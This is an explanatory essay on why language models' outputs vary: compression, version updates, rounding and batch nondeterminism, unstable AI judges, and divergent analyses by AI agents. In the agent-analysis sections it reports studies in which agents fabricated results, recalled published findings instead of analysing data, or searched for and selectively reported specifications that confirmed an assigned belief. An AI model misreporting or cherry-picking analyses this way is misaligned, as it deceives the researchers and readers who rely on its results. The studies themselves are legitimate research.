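Compression only rounds the weights of a finished model, so the compressed model's answers can be compared with the original's. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report even more flips than Dutta and colleagues found. They compressed four models from the usual 16 or more bits per weight to between 8 and 2. On Winogrande, a test of which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after compression to about 6 bits, but it got only 29.4% of items right both times. The other 22.6% it had originally got right became wrong, and the same share went from wrong to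 right.

This example is weaker than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. Two independent sets of guesses, each 52% accurate, would both be right on 27% of items, so Vicuna's answers were close to guesses in the first place.

The study also may not have scored the original and compressed models the same way. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school science questions fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, the mildest compression, then stayed at about 64% to 65% down to 3 bits. Rounding errors grow with fewer bits, so a large drop at 8 bits followed by almost none suggests that something else changed. Rababah and colleagues also report a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on the same questions, but this includes questions that both versions got wrong. Their accuracy figures imply a rate of 15.4%.

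Compression can change long answers much more than short ones, because one different token affects everything after it. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), compressed models kept only about 30% to 50% of the original response's wording in the same order. Most diverged within the first quarter of the response. The number of language errors hardly changed, so the new text was not obviously worse.

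### What a version update can break

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared five pairs of old and new versions from four families of open models. Each model had 7 to 9 billion weights and answered the same questions with greedy decoding and no reasoning mode. The new version's average accuracy was 4 to 20 points higher, depending on the pair.

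After every update, the new version also failed some problems the old version had solved. On HumanEval, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems included in the analysis, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. On MBPP, the old versions solved 121 to 296, and each new version failed 17 to 40 of those.

Some of the lost answers look like changes of interpretation. One question was about a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly gave her weekly income as $7,425, which is 33 classes at $225 each. Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is the income from only 13 classes and results from counting the weekday classes once instead of five times.

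The old model's confidence predicted such losses better on multiple-choice questions than on programming problems. Sheng and Lu measured how often the old model was less confident on a question that was lost than on one that was kept, where 50% is chance. The figure was 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro, the harder multiple-choice exam, but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Confidence in a multiple-choice answer reflects a single choice, while a program can fail because of any line in it.

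They also tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. Of the three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The old version recovered some lost answers, but it also missed questions the new version had learned to answer. These models are all small by current standards, and the programming tests are short, so the exact rates may not apply to updates of larger commercial models.

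A company that updates the model in its complaint sorter should therefore test the new version on messages that the old version labeled correctly, even if the new version's average score is higher. New errors on these messages do not prove that training was underspecified, however, because the new version was usually trained on different data.

### Can multiplicity be useful?

If many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose between them on other grounds. Ganesh and colleagues describe this as searching instead of optimizing. Building fairness directly into training can be difficult because the developer has to turn it into a formula that the training method can handle. It may be easier to train many models, keep the accurate ones, and pick the one that treats groups most equally. The same method can find a simpler model, or one that works better on new data. If the chosen model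 really belongs to F*, the developer gives up almost no accuracy for the improvement.

Teney and colleagues searched more deliberately, by training several models at once and penalising them for relying on the same features. This produced models that used patterns ordinary training had missed, and some of them did better on new kinds of data. But someone still had to choose between the models, using outside knowledge or test data of the new kind. In the toy case, the old messages give no reason to prefer "use d", but a manager who knows that deadlines matter more than money can choose it without losing any accuracy on those messages.

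Searching also risks choosing a model that only looks fair. Suppose a developer trains 50 models, and the true accuracy of each differs by 5 percentage points between two groups of customers. If the test measures this gap with a standard error of 2 points, and the errors are independent across models, the best-looking model will show a gap of only about 0.5 points on average. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a company could, deliberately or by accident, pass a fairness test this way without treating people more fairly. Testing the chosen model on new data would reveal the real gap, as long as the developer does not then choose again.

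## Why can one model answer an identical request differently?

A model might label the complaint about the double charge "urgent" the first time a customer sends it and "routine" the second, even though the wording, prompt, settings and model are the same. The software may be designed to choose tokens at random, and it may also calculate slightly different probabilities each time. Developers can turn off the random choice by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, but this doesn't remove the differences in calculation.

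### Random choice by design

To sample a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. With Jurafsky and Martin's four words, "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08), a number below 0.44 gives "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 gives "the", and so on.

Developers often exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p set to 0.9, top-p sampling excludes "that" because the other three words add up to 0.92. The software then rescales their probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

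This randomness has a purpose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which greedy decoding often produced repetitive text, while top-p sampling came closer to the variety of human writing.

A computer's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. In principle, fixing the seed therefore makes sampled answers repeatable, but it doesn't fix the model's probabilities. If the random number is 0.43995 and the probability of "all" falls from 0.4400 to 0.4399, the output changes from "all" to "the".

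### From a rounding error to a different answer

A model's probabilities can shift between identical requests because computers round numbers. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16, also 16-bit, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23.

When a computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1 gives a rounded total of 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half a step and the total rounds back down both times. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

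A network calculates its vectors and logits by adding up long lists of numbers. To save time, the chip splits a long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. The chip can therefore add the numbers for the same request in a different order when the server is busy.

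Most of these differences are too small to change which token is most probable, but some do change it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

Rounding could erase a lead of almost six points. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. This difference was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in the logit for "know" would explain the change. The other tokens listed kept almost the same probabilities relative to "have", which fits this explanation.

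Once two answers to the same request differ by a word, the model continues each from a different text, so they can become very different, especially if they are long. But a small difference, such as "that" instead of "the", may leave the final answer unchanged.

### What low precision did to test scores

Yuan and colleagues used greedy decoding to test four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of which were reasoning models. Each model answered the same questions in 12 configurations, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The researchers repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

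The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH-500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 | MATH-500: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 |
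| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points looks less dramatic given how small the test is. Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation was only about one point, or five problems.

Developers still commonly compare models on small tests like AIME, where this variation can mislead them. In six of the configurations, all on the same type of chip, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six. A developer who ran each of two models once in BF16 could easily mistake the effect of a different batch size for a better model.

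Most changes in the text also don't show up in accuracy. On MATH-500, this model's answers in BF16 diverged at some point on 99.6% of the problems, though its accuracy barely moved. In FP32, they diverged on 5.8%.

FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before the chip multiplies with them. The conversion can't restore digits that a weight has already lost, but the sums keep many more digits, so the order of addition rarely affects which token the model picks. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and also solved 13 AIME problems in all six configurations. It doesn't reduce the amount of calculation, because the arithmetic still runs in FP32.

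A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to what users will see. Under greedy decoding, the FP32 model got 43.3% on AIME every time. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem, it averaged between 53% and 56%. They recommend sampling many answers and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if time allows only one greedy run. They did not test models with more than 70 billion weights, so the size of the effect in the largest models is uncertain.

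### Why other people's requests matter

In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines argued that changes in the order of additions inside a chip are not the main reason one model can answer an identical request differently. Many programmers used to blame these changes, reasoning that thousands of small processors work in parallel and the order depends on which one finishes first. The argument appeared in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*.

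A race can happen only when processors use an atomic add, which lets them add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Willison (2025), a programmer who had believed the older explanation, quotes the post's statement that in a typical pass through a language model "there is usually not a single atomic add present". A server that processes exactly the same batch twice usually gets the same numbers.

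A user can't repeat the whole batch, because its size changes with the number of other people using the service. The server can therefore be deterministic given everything it receives, while each customer sees answers that vary for no visible reason. Willison also quotes the post's point that this happens on other kinds of processor as well as graphics chips.

Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions depends on how the chip schedules its parallel work, which is closer to the older view. Their experiment doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because they compared different batch sizes and hardware rather than repeating one batch exactly.

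One remedy is batch invariance. *IsoExec* (2026), from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, defines this as neither the batch size nor the other requests in a batch affecting the calculation for a given request. Thinking Machines achieved it by rewriting matrix multiplication, attention, and RMSNorm, which rescales the vectors, so that they always add in the same order. The rounding errors remain, but they are the same every time. LayerCast instead usually makes the errors too small to matter.

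The researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first split didn't introduce a contradiction. With the rewritten operations, all 1,000 completions were identical.

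A fixed order is slower because the chip can't always split each sum in the fastest way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own, which runs in the program SGLang. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option that has been tested on a list of models and turns off some optimisations.

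Batch invariance on one set-up also doesn't guarantee the same answer on another. Splitting a model across four chips instead of two divides the sums differently, and vLLM describes separate work on making results match across such set-ups.

Some developers accept the slowdown because small numerical differences can disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, one program often generates the answers while another updates the weights. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, so the updates don't quite match the model that produced the answer. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, a small Qwen3 model earned less reward over 100 training steps when the two programs used different calculations than when their results matched exactly.

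### Reruns of hosted models and AI judges

Most people use models through a company's servers and can't choose the number format or the batch size. In an early attempt to measure how much outputs vary as a result, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to only half of the questions, and never produced ten identical texts for the same question.

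The study also reports a gap of up to 70 points between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy, which readers can easily misread because no run scored either figure. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were the same every time. This fits the shared-server explanation, although they could only speculate about what happened on the companies' machines. Those models are now several generations old, but newer hosted models in the option-order experiment also changed some answers when the same request was repeated exactly. GPT-6 Luna did so far more often than GPT-6.1 Sol.

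Variation between reruns also affects how researchers compare models. Many leaderboards use an AI judge, a model that reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested whether such judges repeat their verdicts at temperature 0 with a fixed model version. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the answers of ten models with those of a reference model on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. It made every comparison ten times on the same answers, so any change in verdict came from the judge.

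| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,000 | 8,050 |
| Chance that two reruns disagree | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Comparisons whose verdict ever changed | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| Chance that two reruns disagree on those comparisons | 39.6% | 39.1% |

The chance of disagreement in the second row is the product of the two rows below it. For Arena-Hard, 0.125 × 0.396 is about 0.05. Most verdicts never changed across the ten runs. When k of the runs choose one answer and the rest choose the other, k(10 − k) of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree. A 9–1 split makes 20% of the pairs disagree, and an even split makes 56% disagree. The observed rate for the unstable comparisons was 39%, so many of them were quite evenly divided. A tester who reruns each comparison only once will miss about 60% of the unstable ones.

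Some judges were much more consistent than others. Two reruns of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on AlpacaEval. But Ayyagari did not prevent caching, in which a server returns a stored reply instead of generating a new one. Caching makes a judge look more consistent than it is, so all these rates are lower bounds. If the servers cached more of Haiku's replies than Sonnet's, that could also explain part of the gap between them.

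The cause of the changes is uncertain too. Plausible causes include rounding that varies with the number of requests processed in a batch, and differences in hardware between servers. Some models also send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and other people's requests can affect which ones. Ayyagari treats all three as hypotheses because a customer of a cloud service can't observe them.

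Gemini's overall rankings changed little when its verdicts changed. The same five models took the top five places in every rerun, and no model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Models with similar win rates sometimes swapped places, as Llama 4 Maverick (39.6%) and Llama 3.3 70B (39.3%) did in four of the ten reruns on AlpacaEval. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable. On Arena-Hard, more than half of the pairs of its reruns had different models in the top three.

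Even a perfectly repeatable judge would not make small differences in rank trustworthy. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate statistically. The number was still six when Ayyagari removed the variation between reruns from the calculation, because 500 prompts are too few to separate models that close.

### Does determinism hide a model's uncertainty?

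Joshi and colleagues object to treating identical outputs as the goal. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that reducing these to one fixed answer hides what else the model might have done. Under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, a sorter that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.51 will label the complaint "urgent" every time, just as it would if the probability were 0.99.

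The risk is greatest for rare failures. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its sampled answers to a prompt. A greedy run will probably never produce such an answer, however often a tester repeats it, while 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one. Joshi and colleagues also report that testing with single greedy answers underestimates both what models can do and how easily they fail. The AIME results support the claim about what models can do, since the greedy score was about ten points below the sampled average.

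These are good arguments against judging a model by one greedy answer, but much weaker arguments against making the calculation repeatable. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by the system, yet their case against determinism is mostly about losing sampling. Sampling can also be repeatable. With LMSYS's deterministic mode, a tester can draw 100 answers with 100 different seeds and later reproduce any of them. In Yuan and colleagues' sampling experiment, Qwen2.5-7B running in FP32 had exactly the same average accuracy on AIME in all six configurations, even though the individual answers were random draws.

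Variation caused by rounding is also a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. If a model assigns two labels probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, sampling produces the less likely label 48% of the time. Under greedy decoding, rounding might never produce that label, or might produce it only when the server is busy, because the effect of rounding depends on the hardware and the number of other users as well as on the model.

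Joshi and colleagues propose two looser goals. Distributional reproducibility means different answers keep appearing with the same frequencies, and semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the words change. Both are closer to what most users need than identical text. Joshi and colleagues also accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether it should be the default, given how much it slows a model down.

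The security argument against determinism has some force. If a prompt gets past a model's safeguards once, a fully deterministic system will let it through every time. But developers can also reproduce the failure while they fix it, and if the service samples with a seed the user can't choose, an attacker can't rely on the same prompt working again. A company that wants its complaint sorter to be repeatable can keep the uncertainty visible by recording each label's probability and sending a message whose label has a probability of 0.51 to a member of staff.

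## What happens when AI agents analyse the same dataset?

In 2018, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues published an experiment in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, attribute disagreements like this to a series of reasonable decisions, not to mistakes or lack of skill.

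In one experiment, 164 teams of finance researchers analysed the same dataset and disagreed about the results. Their work took about 27 person-years. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 150 AI agents, which also disagreed. That experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

### Forks and specification curves

A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible, and a specification is a full set of choices, one for each fork. Suppose the company with the complaint sorter wants to know whether customers who wait more than two days for a reply are more likely to leave. An analyst has to decide whether "leaving" means closing the account or buying nothing for six months, whether to include business customers, and whether to adjust for how much each customer used to spend. These three forks have two options each, so there are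 2³ = 8 specifications. Ten such forks would give 1,024.

Multiverse analysis means running many defensible specifications instead of one. Analysts often show the results in a specification curve, which plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their confidence intervals. A grid below the curve marks the choices behind each estimate. If the low estimates all come from specifications that define leaving as closing the account, the grid shows this.

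### Different analyses from the same instructions

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) tested how much an analysis varies when the request stays the same. The data were 3,718 records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code to combine 12 yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate each organisation's reappointment rate, and estimate how that rate varied with the number of appointments. Six models received the instructions either in one prompt or in five steps. Each model ran each version ten times at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 480 attempts.

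Runs with identical settings often gave different estimates, even at temperature 0. The slopes differed in size and sometimes in direction. Like the human analysis, most runs found no significant relationship, but a few of the single-prompt runs could have led a reader to report one.

The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests they came from a few distinct choices. Most of the differences arose during data preparation. For example, 1.5% of the records had no organisation name. One script might drop these records while another treats them as a separate organisation, so the two scripts would run the regression on different data. The study covers only one task, and the models couldn't look at their results and revise the code, as an agent normally would.

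Gao and Xiao gave their agents more freedom by letting each one choose its own measure for every hypothesis. They gave 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6 ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed.

For a hypothesis about trading volume, the agents' estimates of annual change had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of 10.69 percentage points. Almost all of this spread came from the choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume had risen by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it had fallen by 4.6%. Within each group, the interquartile range was only 0.11 to 0.25 points.

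The overall interquartile range was large because the agents split between two measures. Sixty of the 150 counted shares and most of the others used dollars, so the 25th percentile fell in the first group and the 75th in the second. The range was therefore close to the distance between the two groups' typical answers, 6.1 + 4.6 = 10.7 points.

Both answers can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. If the number of shares falls by 4.6% and the price rises by 11.2%, dollar volume rises by 6.1% (0.954 × 1.112 = 1.061). "Trading volume" could mean either measure, so the agents answered two different questions. This could not be detected from the p-values, because every estimate was statistically significant, whether it showed a rise or a fall.

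Other disagreements were harder to trace. For market efficiency, no single analytical choice explained more than 17% of the variation in results. Some agents measured it by autocorrelation, which shows whether one price movement helps to predict the next. Agents that ignored the sign of the autocorrelation typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

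### Why review did not bring agreement

After the agents submitted their reports, two AI reviewers rated each one and described its main weaknesses. The agents then revised their work, and 42% changed a measure. But the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. For trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the median estimate and 40% moved away from it.

The reviews gave agents reasons to change their analyses but no shared reason to prefer one measure. Counting shares ignores their price, and counting dollars mixes trading activity with price changes. A reviewer can fairly criticise either choice, so reviews can push agents in opposite directions.

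Next, each agent read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised its work again. Among agents whose measures converged, the interquartile range shrank by 80% to 99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure used in the top reports. For trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. A convincing argument for one measure should have moved both groups towards it. Gao and Xiao therefore attribute the changes to imitation. Having agents read poorly rated reports would test this explanation more directly.

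Agents can also agree because they share a habit, even if they never see each other's work. When 35 agents running on OpenAI models repeated the first stage, 34 counted shares, and the interquartile range for volume fell to 1.7 points. Anyone who saw only these results might think the question had one clear answer. All 50 Opus agents chose the same type of measure for market efficiency, while 87% of the Sonnet agents chose another.

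All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance experiment calculated relative changes instead. The instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trend lines by asking for an average change per year. Even so, a large group of agents can miss an approach that many people would consider normal.

### How far can a prompt steer an analysis?

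Bertran and colleagues deliberately varied the agents' instructions. They used the soccer data, data from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American survey data on television news and political views. For each dataset they fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree by measuring different things, as agents had with trading volume.

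Agents based on four models worked under five personas, or role descriptions. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The fourth required the agent to search exhaustively for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, using only technically defensible methods. The fifth added an instruction, in capital letters, to achieve this by any means.

A separate AI auditor read each run's code and full record, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the doubting one, by 34 percentage points on the survey data and 66 on the programming experiment. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most confirmation-seeking persona and 21% under the doubting one. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap was modest between the doubting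 persona and one that believed the hypothesis but wasn't instructed to search for support.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a much clearer effect of belief. It studied four disputed questions: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 an opposing one. None were told to reach a particular result.

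Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions about immigration. They estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same survey data, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap (calculated from unrounded figures). A gap of 0.8 points remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship.

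A comparison of the prompts suggests why the two studies differ:

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | The hypothesis is probably true, or probably false | A strong view on the subject, such as that immigration laws should be much tougher |
| **Reminders** | The prompt states the belief once | The prompt tells the agent to recall its perspective in each of ten rounds |
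| **Search** | The agent decides how many analyses to try | The agent must run ten models in each round, varying seven kinds of choice |
| **Quantity to estimate** | Fixed in advance | Chosen by the agent in the main experiment |

In the first round, Miao and colleagues' agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results on all four questions, which fits the modest effect that Bertran and colleagues found. The gap between them grew over the following rounds and widened again at the end, when the agents had to pick one of their 100 results as the main finding. A belief therefore seems to matter most when an agent has many results to interpret and choose from.

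Random variation alone can produce estimates that support opposite conclusions. If 100 independent estimates follow a normal distribution around zero, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the lowest about 2.5 below. Two agents could run the same 100 analyses and report opposite findings, without making up any results, by each picking a different estimate. This helps explain why a gap remained in the shuffled data.

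The agents' written reasoning shows how their assigned beliefs affected the search. Two agents with opposing views obtained similar negative estimates from a simple model. The agent opposed to immigration took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The agent in favour of immigration attributed the estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. The adjustment is reasonable, but the agent chose it after seeing a result that conflicted with its assigned belief.

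The freedom to choose what to estimate probably isn't the main explanation, because Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated the immigration experiment with the quantity to estimate fixed. However, they compared average estimates, while Bertran and colleagues compared the share of runs that supported a hypothesis, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. The two studies also used different models. A better test would give Bertran and colleagues' believing and doubting personas the same ten rounds of search.

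Miao and colleagues' results support the claim that stating a belief makes agents diverge when the agents are also reminded of it, told to run many analyses and asked to choose one. The results don't support their broader conclusion that stating a belief is enough on its own.

### When a model labels the data

AI can also change a study's conclusion before the statistical analysis begins. Researchers often use language models to label texts, for example by political position or tone, and then test whether the labels differ between groups.

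Suppose the company compares 500 complaints from its app with 500 sent by email, and 30% of each group are really urgent. A model labels every email correctly but calls 10% of the routine app messages urgent, perhaps because people write more abruptly on their phones. The company would then find that 37% of app complaints and 30% of emails are urgent. This difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) but comes entirely from the model's errors, even though 96.5% of its labels are correct. A second model with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are spread evenly across both groups, would show almost no difference.

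Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) measured how often labelling errors change conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and several prompts, and collected 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported.

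Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05, because a few changed labels can then move the result across the threshold. The error rate also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts. These models are old by current standards, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

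A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Like the conflict share, this figure depends on how many combinations the researchers tried, so it doesn't mean that an honest researcher who picks one combination would be wrong 94% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking, the practice of trying different statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. Changing the model or prompt alters the data rather than the analysis, so fixing the analysis in advance doesn't prevent the problem. Careful prompt writing also gave little protection, as prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. The model's labelling performance accounted for only 8%.

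Human labels protected better against false positives. Using just 100 human labels alone produced a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a statistical correction. Corrections can lower the false positive rate, but they increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### Defensible disagreement and plain error

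A more precise question can resolve a defensible disagreement, but an error is still wrong however precise the question is. If Gao and Xiao had asked for the number of shares traded, the answer in dollars would not have been relevant.

The agents made many outright errors. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some made up results, and others recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. In the main experiment, fewer than 1% of the analyses confused the direction of the effect, and the auditor missed some of these. In Cui and Alexander's study, Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when given the task in one prompt, but none when given it in five steps, because it mishandled a file path.

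Miao and colleagues asked reviewers whether each analysis had an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, or 86%. People with PhD-level statistical training reviewed 40 of them, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31, or 78%. Analyses on both sides of each question passed, which is good evidence that opposing conclusions don't require obviously bad methods.

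However, the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. Their average agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They also read structured summaries instead of the code, and another agent had already checked the analyses and repaired faulty statistical tests. The pass rates therefore don't measure how often an agent's original work was sound.

AI auditors have similar limits. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor, although it was also one of the four models that did the analyses. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of each other model's runs. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have been more likely to accept choices it would have made itself.

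### Testing published results against alternatives

If agents can find many defensible analyses cheaply, they can also show whether a published result depends on choosing a particular one. Gao and Xiao did this for ten studies from a management journal. One agent listed the points where each study could have been analysed differently, and another judged which options were valid and chose the significance test before seeing any estimates. Other agents ran the remaining specifications and checked the code. The median cost was $56 per paper.

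All ten original results could be reproduced from the authors' data. The agents then calculated 1,755 alternative estimates and counted how many had the same direction as the published result, and how many of those were also statistically significant. The table shows the results for six of the papers.

| Paper | Same direction | Same direction and significant | Main finding of the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
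| **A** | 100% | 30% | The effect was about half as large without controls measured after the policy began |
| **C** | 95% | 3% | The original test overstated the amount of independent evidence |
| **E** | 22% | 0% | The published effect came from comparisons with groups that had already received the treatment |
| **F, main result** | 100% | 67% | The result held in every specification that used the authors' preferred form of the model |
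| **H** | 77% | 0% | The effect was not significant in a test based on the study's own random assignment |
| **J** | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant specifications also showed an "effect" before the action took place |

Paper C studied a treatment that applied to whole regions, so a thousand observations from one region don't provide a thousand independent tests of it. When the agents accounted for this, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.150. Paper J shows why counting significant results isn't enough. Almost half of its specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an effect before there could have been one.

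The papers often said little or nothing about the choices that mattered most. Five of the ten explicitly described a result or method as sound when their own data did not support that description. One paper stated that a stricter significance test left its results unchanged, but every main result lost significance under that test.

These percentages depend on the agents' choices. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, it chose a different significance test, and support rose from 0% to 38%. For another paper, it never proposed an adjustment for pre-treatment trends, and support rose from 10% to 46%. Low support can also mean that an alternative specification has too little data to detect a real effect. Gao and Xiao selected only five of the papers at random, so the results don't show how reliable the journal is overall.

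Miao and colleagues propose a single number for how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. They call it the m-value. If T is the result of a randomly chosen acceptable analysis of the same data, and t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

An m-value of 0.03 means that 1.5% of the alternative analyses gave a result at least as extreme in the same direction. For the immigration question, the researchers compared 897 human analyses with 4,392 from agents. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected if they had been typical of the agents' analyses.

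Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with selective reporting by the human teams. But the agents may also have tried too narrow a range of methods. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never used, and Gao and Xiao found that their agents overlooked a method that most human teams preferred. A human result could look extreme because the agents all left out the method behind it. An extreme result also isn't necessarily wrong, since the best method may be one that few agents choose.

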